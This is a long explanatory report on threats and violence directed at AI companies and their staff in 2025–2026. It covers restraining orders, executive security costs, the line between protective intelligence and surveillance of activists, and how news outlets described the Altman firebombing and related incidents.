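A warning can reach a company through a guard, a customer support agent, a worried friend of the suspect, or a message typed to a chatbot. Whoever receives it should save the exact words, because a paraphrase can omit important details. In PetaPixel's summary of the lobby incident, the man told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". Ellis and colleagues, working from records of the incident, add that he said he needed to warn someone. This detail makes it more likely that he meant his words as a sincere warning, though a person making a threat could say the same thing.

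The company's security team then tries to find out who the person is, whether they have been in touch before, and whether they could reach the target. The team can take some steps on its own, such as banning the person's account, showing guards a photograph, or moving the target to another building. Anthropic banned the account of the man who wrote about a rifle (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*). If the danger is immediate, the team calls 911; otherwise it files a report.

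| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company security | Ban an account or a visitor, brief guards, protect the target | Can't search a home or compel answers |
| Local police | Interview the person, visit their home, make an arrest, take them for psychiatric assessment | Need legal grounds, and help from other forces if the person lives elsewhere |
| FBI | Investigate threats sent across state lines and other federal crimes | Needs a possible federal offence |
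| Criminal court | Jail a defendant or order them to stay away | Needs a criminal case |
| Civil court | Order someone to stay away without a criminal case | Needs to know who the person is |

In California, police can also ask a judge for a gun violence restraining order, which takes away a dangerous person's guns without charging them with a crime. The order can last up to 21 days at first, and one to five years after a hearing. A company can't request one against a stranger, so it has to persuade the police to request it.

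Threats typed online often cross state lines, which gives the FBI jurisdiction. Sending a threat of injury across state lines is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The Oklahoma customer's message about his pistol went to a company in California, so it could have qualified. But in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the speaker was at least reckless, meaning he knew others could take his words as a threat of violence and sent them anyway. The customer would have a plausible defence if he thought only Claude would read his message.

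Police may also lack evidence. Federal privacy law restricts what some online services can hand over, and it is unsettled how far it covers chatbots. Where the law applies, a company can still voluntarily share messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Otherwise, officers can ask a judge for a search warrant. After the rifle message, the Anthropic employee who spoke to police said he wasn't worried for his safety, which would have made it hard to claim an emergency. A company that reports a threat mainly to have it on record may give officers too little to act on.

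### Workplace violence restraining orders

Section 527.8 of California's Code of Civil Procedure lets an employer ask a civil court for a workplace violence restraining order on an employee's behalf, without waiting for a prosecutor. Since January 2025, the employee's union can ask too. Employees can't apply under this section themselves, but they can seek a civil harassment order. Before filing, the employer has to give the employee a chance to decline to be named in the temporary order, which matters because the person who made the threat will see it. Contractors who work at the site count as employees, so an order can protect a hired guard.

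The employer has to show three things:

1. An employee has suffered violence, a credible threat of violence or, since 2025, harassment. A threat to the employee's immediate family can also count.
2. The conduct happened at the workplace, or a reasonable person would understand the threat as one that could be carried out there.
3. The person is likely to do it again unless the court steps in. A California appeal court required this in *Scripps Health v. Marin* (1999).

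A judge can grant a temporary order within about a day, without hearing from the other side, if the employer offers reasonable proof and shows that an employee would otherwise suffer great or irreparable harm. The order normally lasts until a hearing about three weeks later, where the employer needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The final order can last up to three years, and a judge can renew it for up to three more.

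A restraining order can ban contact, keep the person it names away from the office and the employee's home, and cover relatives who live with the employee. The person must also give up any guns. The order's main practical value is that deliberately breaking it is a crime. Standing on a sidewalk outside an office is normally lawful, but police can arrest someone for it if an order requires them to stay away. Criminal courts can impose similar limits on defendants, as they did on Reichstadter and Kaufmyn.

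These requirements are easier to meet than those for a criminal threat, because the employer does not have to prove that anyone threatened death or serious injury. The Oklahoma customer's message might have justified a temporary order. A longer order would have been harder to get after he said the company was right to report him, because that suggests he was unlikely to repeat the threat.

In the job applicant's case, the obstacles include the false name and the possibility that a threat against employees' children concerns their homes or schools rather than the workplace. Someone also normally has to hand the person the court papers before the hearing, which would have been difficult with Kirchner, who had disappeared.

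The law doesn't allow workplace violence orders against constitutionally protected speech, so a company can't use one to stop a picket that merely embarrasses it. An order can also make things worse, since a person with a fixed grievance may treat it as a new insult. None of the published accounts of these incidents mentions an AI company seeking such an order.

### What the companies spend

US securities rules require public companies to disclose what they pay to guard their best-paid executives away from work, because regulators generally treat such security as a personal benefit. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent, wrote that it does not consider its chief executive's protection a personal benefit, but it reported the cost as part of his pay. Anthropic published its first figures in October 2026, in the filing for its stock market listing. Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary,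 revocable’, Anthropic says*, checked those figures against the filing.

The table gives costs for 2025. The Nvidia figure comes from Benefits and Pensions Monitor, which attributes it to company filings. The others come from the companies' own disclosures.

| Company and executive | Security cost | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei (chief executive) | $2,745,874 | Personal security; excludes $97,055 for private flights |
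| Anthropic, Daniela Amodei (president) | $1,293,629 | Personal protection, home security and transport |
| Alphabet, Sundar Pichai (chief executive) | $8,803,400 | Home security, monitoring, car and driver, and protection on all travel |
| Alphabet, Philipp Schindler (chief business officer) | $581,864 | Personal security, with no breakdown |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg (chief executive) | $22,498,301 | $8,498,301 for security at home and on personal travel, plus a $14 million allowance; excludes about $2.5 million for private flights |
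| Meta, Javier Olivan (chief operating officer) | $1,027,700 | Personal security; excludes $913,076 to cover the tax on it |
| Nvidia | About $3.5 million | No breakdown; up from $690,000 in 2023 |

The totals are not strictly comparable. Meta withholds tax from Zuckerberg's allowance, so he had less than $22.5 million to spend on protection, and he can carry unused money into another year. Other totals understate the cost of security. Tesla disclosed only $500,000 for Elon Musk, but Fortune (2025) reported that this was a small part of the real cost because he has his own security company. The table has no figures for Altman or for Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind but is not among the executives in Alphabet's pay table.

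Anthropic's figures also predate the firebombing, so they can't show how the company responded to it. Lin points out that the company did not disclose its 2024 spending, so it is impossible to tell whether costs rose sharply in 2025. Anthropic's board justified the spending by citing "bona fide business-related, heightened security concerns". This wording closely resembles a federal tax regulation under which some security costs don't count as an executive's taxable income. The board may well have been worried, but because the phrase is partly legal language, it is weak evidence of how much danger the Amodeis faced.

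Large companies are spending more on executive security. The research firm Equilar found that 39.7% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, gave top executives some security benefit in 2025, up from 23.5% in 2021. The median value more than tripled, from about $44,000 to $136,000. Equilar's research director attributes much of the recent rise to the killing of Brian Thompson. However, Meta's direct security costs and allowance for Zuckerberg fell by 8% in 2025, the year after Thompson's death, from about $24.4 million in 2024. Meta attributes such changes partly to his travel schedule.

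### Changes after the firebombing

The Information reported booming demand for bodyguards after the attack on Altman's home. One technology founder noticed larger security details around other chief executives at industry events and wondered whether to hire more guards himself. Hamilton said clients were more willing to accept safe rooms and armoured vehicles, which advisers had recommended for years. Anthropic began protecting its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, in 2026, but has not disclosed the month or the cost.

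Much of this protection began before the firebombing, which probably sped up its adoption. Lin, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024. OpenAI hired a former FBI official to run corporate security in August 2025, three months before it locked its offices. In October, Fortune (2025) described companies across industries adding security at executives' homes after several killings. The founder in The Information's story had seen Nvidia's chief executive with at least five guards the year before.

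There is less evidence that executives now speak in public less often. Ellis and colleagues report that executives are reconsidering how they talk about their products, which could mean choosing different words without making fewer appearances. Altman spoke at a Semafor conference in November 2026. Some executives may have turned down invitations without telling anyone, but nobody has published a count of appearances before and after April.

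### Who goes without

Executives get far more protection than other staff, partly because guards are expensive. Staffing one guard post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or more than four full-time people. At a hypothetical rate of $75 an hour, that would cost about $657,000. Anthropic's spending on Dario Amodei's security would pay for roughly four such posts. Providing one for each of 5,000 employees would cost more than $3 billion a year.

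Leaders face extra danger because they are well known, but many of the reported threats were against offices, ordinary employees or their children.

Companies could afford temporary protection for the few employees who are threatened by name. At a hypothetical rate of $75 an hour, a guard outside an engineer's home for 12 hours a night over two weeks would cost $12,600. Meta already protects some senior executives in response to specific threats. AI companies have not said publicly whether they would do the same for a junior researcher.

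Guards take on much of the risk. One of the two attempted murder charges over the firebombing concerns a guard. Many of these buildings use contract guards, who often earn far less than the engineers they protect. The union representing many of Allied Universal's guards has been seeking higher pay, better healthcare and more training in its California contract talks since about April 2026.

Protection can also cut leaders off from people with a legitimate reason to reach them. An investigator served Altman with a subpoena on a theatre stage after colleagues had reportedly tried to serve it at OpenAI's headquarters, and Reichstadter's hunger strike did not get him a meeting with Amodei. Amodei may have had security reasons for staying away, or he may not have wanted to negotiate with a hunger striker. Outsiders can't tell which, so a company can cite safety to avoid any meeting it doesn't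 want. Holding such meetings by video would remove most of the physical danger.

### Whether the measures work

Little public evidence shows which measures prevent attacks, because attacks are so rare. Suppose an unguarded company suffers a serious attack once in 50 years on average, and guards halve that rate. Over ten years, a researcher would expect four attacks on 20 unguarded companies and two on 20 guarded ones. But more than a quarter of the time, the guarded companies would by chance suffer at least as many attacks as the unguarded ones. A real comparison would be even harder to interpret, because the companies that buy the most protection are often the ones attackers most want to reach. Protection may also divert an attack to an easier target instead of preventing it.

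Research from other settings helps only a little. Much of the research on restraining orders concerns domestic violence, where the two people usually know each other, so its findings may not apply to a stranger who is angry with a company. Many of the experts whom reporters quote on bodyguards also sell bodyguard services.

Companies would learn more from near misses than from attacks because near misses are more common. A company could record each time someone got past a badge reader, who noticed, and how far the person went. Publishing the details might help intruders, but companies could share them confidentially and compare what stopped people.

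## When watching for threats becomes watching critics

Security teams try to identify dangerous people early, because a guard who first meets one in the lobby has only minutes to respond. To do this, they read what strangers write and keep notes on some of them. In September 2026, several outlets reported that Anthropic was building a system to track people who oppose AI. The claim comes from a single investigation whose evidence does not fully support the headlines, although Anthropic's job advertisements give its critics some grounds for concern.

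### Protective intelligence and political monitoring

Protective intelligence means gathering and assessing information about people who may attack someone, so that guards or police can act first. An analyst starts from a sign of possible danger, such as a threatening letter or a call from a worried friend, and tries to judge whether the person is moving towards violence. In its job advertisement *Protective Intelligence Analyst*, Anthropic asks for someone to study "patterns of concerning behavior, indicators of escalation toward violence, and mitigating factors". Mitigating factors matter because an analyst needs reassuring facts to close a case.

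Monitoring political opposition starts from what people believe or which group they belong to. A company might do it to learn a campaign's plans or prepare a reply. The same analyst could use the same search tools to watch for threats, so the method of collection is a poor way to tell the two apart.

| Feature | Protective intelligence | Monitoring opponents |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers collection | Behaviour that suggests possible violence | Opinions, membership or attendance at protests |
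| Who is covered | One person of concern, and others only where they help to assess that person | A whole movement, including organisers and donors |
| How long the notes last | Until a scheduled review finds no remaining concern | Indefinitely, or as long as the campaign |
| Who receives them | Guards, the person at risk and sometimes police | Lobbyists, lawyers and press officers as well |
| Who checks the work | Someone outside the team who can close a file | Nobody outside the team |

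Investigating a real threat can turn into monitoring a critic. If a team finds that the person who wrote the threat is harmless but keeps following their politics for years, it is no longer doing protective intelligence. Companies also watch for events, such as a march that will close a street. For this they need to know the time and place, but not who is taking part.

### What the September 2026 reports established

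Boguslaw published the original investigation on 9 September, writing that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system" aimed at activists who object to the pace of AI development. Two retellings followed within a day, Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) and Krištopaitytė's *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (2026). Boguslaw relied on an interview that Anthropic's security staff gave alongside one of their suppliers, a job advertisement, and earlier reporting by the Wall Street Journal and the San Francisco Standard. He did not cite internal documents or any activist who had discovered that the company was following them.

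The supplier, samdesk, sells alerts about breaking events. In the interview, an Anthropic security manager recalled that samdesk had given the team about an hour's notice that a protest would start earlier than planned. Staff then took a visiting executive by another route to a hotel's service entrance. So Anthropic does use a tool to learn when and where protests will happen. But in the quoted remarks, the manager does not say what the protest was about, and it may have had nothing to do with AI. Nor does the manager describe anyone tracking the protesters.

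The trip also happened earlier than the coverage implies. The interview is apparently the one advertised in samdesk's *Inside a Modern GSOC*. Security Magazine's *Inside a Modern GSOC* (2025) dates it to 24 June 2025, although the two list slightly different speakers. The manager said the trip was "last year", which would be 2024. In samdesk's *How modern GSOCs are closing blind spots in risk detection* (2025), the firm says it scans "public and exclusive sources" for incidents such as infrastructure failures and disasters, and that another customer, DoorDash, uses the alerts to warn delivery workers of local dangers.

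The job advertisement is better evidence for Boguslaw's claim. In August 2026 Anthropic sought a specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", and it listed activism as one of those threats, between crime and attacks by foreign states. The job would include research on "specific threats, actors, and events". An earlier Anthropic advertisement, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, online by June, has nearly the same list of threats but omits "investigate" and does not mention research on actors. The August wording is broad enough to cover research on individual campaigners.

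In the June advertisement, Anthropic separates its protective intelligence team, which assesses individuals and groups who may endanger staff, from the team that follows the wider world, and lists activism under the second team. The entry may refer only to disruptions such as road closures. It could also mean that the company treats activism as a background condition, like geopolitical instability, or that a team is studying activists whether or not they show any sign of violence.

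Anthropic's job posting *Protective Intelligence Specialist*, online by November 2025, described the company's security team as protecting "people, assets, operations, and reputation". Boguslaw did not quote this phrase, though it is the one that should worry critics most. The specialist would monitor social media and the dark web, investigate "persons of interest" and share information with police. A journalist or campaigner who poses no physical danger can still damage a company's reputation. The word "reputation" may be corporate boilerplate, but Anthropic could easily have left it out of a posting for a job about preventing violence.

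Boguslaw calls Anthropic's approach "pre-crime", an idea Common Dreams traces to Philip K. Dick's science fiction. The security programme manager in the interview spoke of "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management", an aspiration many corporate security teams would share. Common Dreams wrongly applied the pre-crime label to the advertised job. Its example of prediction was the user who told Claude about a rifle and Dario Amodei, a case it misdated to 2025. The user had mentioned a weapon and a victim, so Anthropic was reacting to an apparent threat and did not need to predict anything from his politics.

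Parts of what Boguslaw described were certainly in use. Anthropic bought samdesk's alerts, and it told the Journal in July 2026 that "we track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", so it keeps information on individuals. No published evidence shows that it opened a file on anyone merely for protesting, or that it built software to follow activists as a group. A company would have little reason to publicise either, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

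Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), a Turkish article published three days later, reported that Anthropic rejects the claims. Common Dreams carried no denial, and without Anthropic's wording, readers can't tell whether the company disputes the monitoring itself or only how it was described.

### Why a company would watch

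Fein and Vossekuil's study showed that some attackers tell other people their plans beforehand. Today, attackers may post those plans on public forums, where a security team that reads only mail sent to the company will miss them.

California's workplace violence law also requires most employers to have procedures for identifying and evaluating hazards, and an employer that ignored a public threat would struggle to defend its inaction after an attack. According to Common Dreams, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that AI companies "face significant liability" if they fail to report a user who then commits a crime. OpenAI drew heavy criticism after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, because it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the year before without telling the police.

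Better information can protect activists too. An analyst who knows that a campaigner has spent years in peaceful sit-ins is less likely to overreact to an angry speech. An executive who leaves by another door avoids a confrontation that might go badly for both sides.

These arguments support following up signs of danger, but they are a much weaker reason to read everything a movement writes. In the earlier hypothetical screen, 1 in 57 flagged people was an attacker, but only because everyone screened had already been reported. If a team applied the same screen to a forum where 1 person in 100,000 would attack, about 1 in 5,600 flagged people would be an attacker, and the team would spend almost all its time on people who had done nothing.

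### Why critics object

People who think a company may be keeping notes on them may speak less freely. Many in the AI safety movement hope to work at the companies they criticise, and might fear that a recruiter would see a security file on them. Nobody has measured such an effect among AI activists, but *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Company monitoring may deter people less than government surveillance, because a company can't prosecute them, but critics might still stay away from a public march.

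Professional assessment tools can increase the number of people a company watches. In another version of the analyst advertisement, Anthropic asked for experience with TRAP-18, a list of 18 warning signs for ideologically motivated violence that the psychologist Reid Meloy developed. Some signs concern conduct, such as preparing an attack or telling a third party about it, and others concern background, such as a grievance joined to moral outrage, or an ideology that frames it. Under Meloy's method, assessors should monitor someone who shows only background signs and actively manage the case if any conduct sign appears. That is sensible for someone who has already been reported, but applying it to a whole protest movement could put thousands of peaceful people under watch, because outrage and shared beliefs bring people to protests.

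Monitoring also gives a company power over its opponents. Advance knowledge of a campaign would help the company's lobbyists as much as its guards. A company can also report a critic to the police, and Goldman warned that as AI companies become more hated, they will face more pressure to report people who don't deserve it. The San Francisco Focal reported that Anthropic gave police identifying details of users who made threats in Claude conversations, even when its own security staff doubted the threats. In the rifle case, Anthropic reported the user without showing officers the messages.

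The cost of paying people to read used to limit how much anyone could monitor, and AI removes that limit. In an essay quoted by The Argument, Amodei warned that governments could use AI to transcribe, interpret and "triangulate" information once too voluminous to sort. One day after Boguslaw's article appeared, Anthropic published its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which lists "surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents" among the misuses of Claude. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes users linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran. A state that can imprison dissidents is far more dangerous to them than a company trying to protect its staff. But Anthropic already distinguishes security work from political surveillance when it judges its customers, and it could publish the rule it applies to itself.

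Losing the movement's cooperation could make attacks harder to prevent. In November 2025, Stop AI warned the companies about its own co-founder. Members of such a group may hesitate to give another warning if they expect the company to start a file on all of them.

### A call for violence, a march and an ambiguous post

If someone publicly urges readers to burn down an AI company's offices, security staff have good reason to save the post, identify the author and tell the police, since a reader might act on it even if the author never would. The post may still be lawful. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A security team doesn't have to wait for a crime, but it should limit its investigation to the author and anyone who responds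 by offering help, and leave out people who merely follow the author's account.

When Stop the AI Race held a planned, lawful march on three companies in March 2026, the companies' security staff had a legitimate interest in the route, the timing and the likely size of the crowd. They did not need a list of who attended, and they could have deleted their planning notes after the march. They would have been justified in paying attention to an individual marcher only if that person had earlier threatened an employee or was under a court order to stay away from the building.

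Ambiguous posts are the hardest of these cases. A forum user might write, "Someone has to stop them before it's too late. I'm done waiting." The writer could be announcing an attack, a hunger strike or a move into politics. TRAP-18 lists talk of a last resort as a warning sign, but people who believe extinction may be a few years away often talk about running out of time.

An analyst could reasonably read the rest of the user's public posts for a named target, a weapon, travel plans or a farewell. If none of these appears, the analyst should record why the post seemed harmless and schedule the note for deletion, perhaps after 30 days. Asking a forum moderator whether the person is all right might settle the matter faster, if the moderator trusts the company. Joining a private group under a false name would be out of proportion to two vague sentences. A photograph of an office entrance, posted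 by the same user a week later, would justify a much closer look.

### Other companies and the law

Other technology companies have gone further than Anthropic is known to have. In 2019 CNBC reported that Facebook, now Meta, searched its own network for threats against the company, kept a "be on lookout" list, and sometimes used data from its apps to locate people it considered credible threats. In September 2020 Amazon advertised for analysts to track "labor organizing threats", then withdrew the advertisement and called it inaccurate. The advertisement alone didn't prove what Amazon's security staff did, but two months later Motherboard reported on leaked documents showing that they had been monitoring unions and environmental groups in Europe.

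Less is public about protective intelligence at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. In 2025, OpenAI used subpoenas in its litigation with Elon Musk to gather information about several nonprofits that had criticized it. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the nonprofits, while some of them called the subpoenas intimidation. Unlike someone on a secret watch list, the recipient of a subpoena knows about it and can ask a judge to narrow it.

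The First Amendment restrains governments, so it doesn't stop a company from reading activists' posts. The California Supreme Court held in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994) that the state's constitutional right to privacy does apply to private companies, but only against serious invasions of a reasonable expectation of privacy. An activist would have a far stronger claim if a company infiltrated their private chat than if it read their public posts.

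California's consumer privacy law requires large businesses to keep personal information no longer than reasonably necessary, and to disclose how long they keep it or how they decide. But the law largely exempts information that people have made public, and a business can refuse to delete data it needs to protect someone's physical safety. European law is stricter. It gives political opinions special protection and can apply to a US company that monitors people in Europe, which matters for a movement with roots in Utrecht. People lose some of that protection for opinions they have clearly made public themselves.

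Rules for US police address most of the features in the table. A federal regulation covers criminal intelligence databases that police run with certain federal funds. Officers can't store information about a person's political views or associations in one unless it directly relates to crime and they reasonably suspect that the person is involved. They can share entries only with people who need them for their work, and they must review or remove each entry within five years. The regulation does not cover a company's own files. A company could therefore compile notes on lawful activists that officers could not enter in such a database, offer them to the police, and keep its own copy.

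## How the incidents were reported and counted

Most people know these incidents only from news stories, many of which repeat another outlet's reporting. After the gunfire near Sam Altman's home in April 2026, at least six outlets relied on the San Francisco Standard's account of one police report. Strong wording in an early story can therefore be repeated in many later ones, and anyone who judges the danger by the number of headlines will overestimate it.

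### Naming and describing the suspect in November 2025

WIRED, which broke the story of OpenAI's lockdown on 21 November, withheld Sam Kirchner's name and cut it from the internal message it quoted. That was sensible, since police had arrested nobody and the case against him consisted of what callers had said. But this gave him only limited protection, because WIRED also quoted a distinctive remark of his from an old Stop AI press release, which readers could have searched for.

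Stop AI published Kirchner's name the next day in its warning. City Journal and Wilkins then used it, both citing the group's statement. By then the name was public, so leaving it out would have done little to protect Kirchner.

The outlets differed more in how they described what he had done. Munene wrote of a "credible threat" in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Office After Activist Threat Raises Alarm*. That judgement does not appear in WIRED's report or in the OpenAI messages it quoted. The table compares the wording.

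| Source | Words about the threat | Words about the man |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal message | "expressed interest in causing physical harm" | "from StopAI" |
| WIRED | "purportedly received a threat" | "previously associated with" Stop AI |
| Hoodline | "Alleged Threat" (headline) | "former activist" |
| Wilkins | "Violent Threat" (headline) | "anti-AI diehard" |
| Munene | "credible threat" | "former Stop AI organizer" |
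| City Journal | "credible threats of violence" | "would-be assassin, perhaps armed" |
| Futurism, December | "allegedly threatened to shoot and kill" | "anti-AI activist", "on the run" |
| SFGATE, December | None in the headline | "tech activist" |

In its message, OpenAI relayed information about Kirchner. WIRED and Wilkins reported this as a threat that the company had received from him, though both qualified the claim with "purportedly" or "allegedly". No account describes Kirchner contacting OpenAI.

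Wilkins wrote that it was unclear whether Kirchner was the man who had made the threats, but the article's headline omitted the word "alleged", and a picture caption said that a former activist had reportedly gone missing "after making violent threats". City Journal acknowledged that the man in the 911 report might not have been Kirchner, but suggested in the next paragraph that he might be "an actual would-be assassin". It also credited Stop AI with alerting police to his "stated intentions", although the group had written that it knew of no specific threat.

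By December, some coverage had dropped the earlier qualifiers. A San Francisco Standard headline that Techdirt quotes referred to an activist "whose death threats shut down OpenAI office". Futurism described Kirchner as "on the run", which implies that he knew the police wanted him and was fleeing from them, though nobody had established this. SFGATE covered the same facts as a disappearance and a search by worried friends. Depending on whether they read Futurism or SFGATE, readers would look out for a dangerous fugitive or a man who might need help, and the police and his friends had given reasons for both views.

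Stop AI had expelled him only days earlier, so both "activist" and "former activist" were defensible. But "activist" can suggest that the group still supported him, and "former activist" can suggest that he had left long before. "A co-founder whom Stop AI expelled that week" avoids both implications.

### Headlines about a second attack

Some outlets reported the gunfire of 12 April cautiously from the start. SFist (2026) described a shooting "near" Altman's home and called the firebombing "separate". Fox News (2026) wrote of a "possible gunshot", noted that police had not mentioned Altman, and quoted OpenAI's statement from the morning of 13 April that the incident had no connection with him.

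Other headlines stated a target or motive that police had not announced. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (2026) attributed both events to opposition to OpenAI, although police had announced no motive for the gunfire at the time. Engadget's *Two suspects have been arrested for allegedly shooting at Sam Altman's house* (2026) described a shot near the house as a shot at it. The headline included the word "allegedly", but the police press release did not allege that the shot was fired at the house.

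The confusion may have begun with the choice of preposition in two paraphrases of the Standard's account of the police report. Engadget wrote that the passenger appeared to fire "at" one side of Altman's property, while The Next Web described the passenger firing "on" that side. "At" describes where the passenger aimed, but "on" may describe only where the car was, so the exact wording of the police report matters more than any of the retellings.

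News outlets did not always correct their early stories when new information came out. Engadget updated its article at 2:06 am Eastern time on 14 April, many hours after OpenAI's denial, but only to add details about the firebombing suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama. It kept the headline, left out the denial and wrongly added that he had been charged with murder, when the charge was attempted murder and nobody had died.

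*After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels to the Industrial* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article dated 14 April, was published after OpenAI issued its denial. It opens by stating that Altman's home "was attacked twice in three days", but two paragraphs later it says it is unclear whether the pair in the car targeted him. In mid-May the article still had this wording and no correction. The Daily Wire included the denial, but under a headline about a spike in AI-related violence. Later in April, The Week's *AI: The backlash turns violent* listed the gunshot among its examples of that backlash and did not mention the denial.

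These outlets did not necessarily need to retract their reports, because OpenAI is an interested party and the police had not ruled out a deliberate shot at the house. A fair update would have added OpenAI's denial and changed "at" to "near". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* did both in the phrase "a shooting near his property that the company said was unrelated".

### The label "AI doomer"

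On 13 April, Fortune ran an Associated Press story under a headline that called Moreno-Gama "a 20-year-old AI doomer". The word "doomer" was apparently Fortune's own. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) did not use it in the text of *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*. They wrote that he "was opposed to artificial intelligence" and quoted the court documents. OPB published a later version of the story, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with* (2026), under a headline that gave the charge and did not label him.

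"Doomer" is an informal and usually mocking word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. The word fits Moreno-Gama, who allegedly wrote of "our impending extinction", and a suspect's beliefs belong in a story about his motive. But the label doesn't distinguish him from the many peaceful people who share that belief, including some who work at AI companies. If a headline about a fire at a slaughterhouse called the accused "a 20-year-old vegan", readers would learn something about the likely motive, but some would also become a little more suspicious of vegans. "Man who feared AI would end humanity" gives the same information about one person without naming a group.

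The word is also used too broadly to be useful. Techdirt applies it to a book's authors, to protesters, and to the Zizians, a small group that prosecutors have linked to several killings. City Journal, which is at least as critical of Stop AI, did not consider those killings directly connected to AI activism.

In July, ABC7 San Francisco referred to "the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail", which was still the right wording because no court had decided the case. NonZero Newsletter called him an "extremist", a word that at least refers to the willingness to use violence, but it also stated as fact that he threw the firebomb.

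### Altman's blog post

Altman published a post on his personal blog on the afternoon of 10 April, within hours of the firebombing, with a photograph of his husband and their young child at the top. He wrote that the family normally tried to be private, but that he hoped the picture "might dissuade the next person from throwing a Molotov cocktail at our house". It might deter someone who had thought of him only as a chief executive, but it seems less likely to deter someone who believes that every family in the world is about to die. The photograph also made his family easier to recognise, a risk he presumably considered.

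TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes much of Altman's post, in which he wrote that the device "bounced off the house". If literally true, that would help the prosecution by showing that the throw reached the building. But the FBI agent, drawing on the security video, wrote in an affidavit that the device landed on top of the gate. Altman may have used "house" to mean his property.

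He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", that the industry had to get safety right, and that the democratic process should remain more powerful than companies. He called himself a flawed person and apologised to people he had hurt. He welcomed good-faith criticism, but hoped for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally" and asked everyone to tone down their language and tactics.

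The most disputed passage concerned a magazine profile. A few days before the attack, *The New Yorker* had published a long investigation into whether Altman could be trusted, for which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had interviewed over 100 people. Altman referred to "an incendiary article about me" but, as The Spokesman-Review noted, did not name the magazine. He recalled that someone had told him the day before that the article came at a time of great anxiety about AI and "made things more dangerous for me". He wrote that he had brushed this aside and now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

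Readers took Altman to be suggesting a causal link between the profile and the attack, though he never claimed that the attacker had read it. Their interpretation was reasonable, because he had mentioned the two events together and used the word "incendiary" on the day of a firebombing. He later withdrew the word on X, calling it a "bad word choice" after a "tough day", according to The Decoder.

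He wrote before the public knew anything about the motive. KQED reported that day that police had not released the suspect's identity. Later evidence counts against the profile as a cause. The Next Web dates Moreno-Gama's online essays about extinction to January, and the Associated Press reported that he had joined PauseAI's forum about two years earlier. Prosecutors say he planned the attack for weeks. If they are right, he had formed his beliefs and his plan before the profile appeared. The profile could still have affected his choice of day, but the published extracts from his document are about extinction and do not mention the profile. The Decoder eventually ran its own story, whose title attributed the firebombing to fears of extinction.

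Platformer replied that Altman and his fellow chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. It quoted a 2015 post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It also argued that OpenAI had repeatedly lobbied against the kind of democratic oversight he was now recommending. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but the quotation is accurate. The executives' statements show that journalists did not invent the fear of AI, but not that anyone's rhetoric caused this attack. Blaming Altman's old posts would be as speculative as blaming the profile.

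Farrow did not respond to Altman in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, because he and the host recorded it before they knew the full extent of the attacks. The host added a note condemning violence. Others in Silicon Valley blamed critics of AI more broadly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

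### Whether the incidents are increasing

Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the attacks on Altman showed "an escalating pattern of violence". The examples that follow are the shots at an Indianapolis councilman's home and an election in a town near St Louis, where voters removed council members who had approved a data centre. Elections are meant to be an alternative to violence, so including one makes the pattern look longer without adding an attack.

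Several different counts get mixed together in this way, and each can rise while the number of attacks stays the same.

| Count | What it measures | What else can make it rise |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to police | Incidents that someone chose to report | A company decides to report more of them |
| Security vendors' counts of online threats | Posts that match the vendor's search terms | More sites scanned, wider terms, reposts |
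| Local opposition groups | Organised objection to projects | More projects, or a more thorough search for groups |
| Opinion surveys | How people feel about AI | Any bad news about AI |
| News stories | Editors' interest | One dramatic event |

Police reports are the closest of these to what people worry about, but they are hard to compare between years. Police usually file threats by offence, not by the victim's industry, so finding the relevant ones means reading reports one by one, as the Standard did to find at least nine from Anthropic in 2026. Nobody has published a comparable figure for 2025. Even if that figure were lower, the rise might reflect more reporting rather than more threats. If a hypothetical company received 40 alarming messages every year and reported 5% of them in one year and 25% the next, police would record two and then ten. Companies had good reason to report more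 in 2026, after the firebombing and the criticism of OpenAI for not reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

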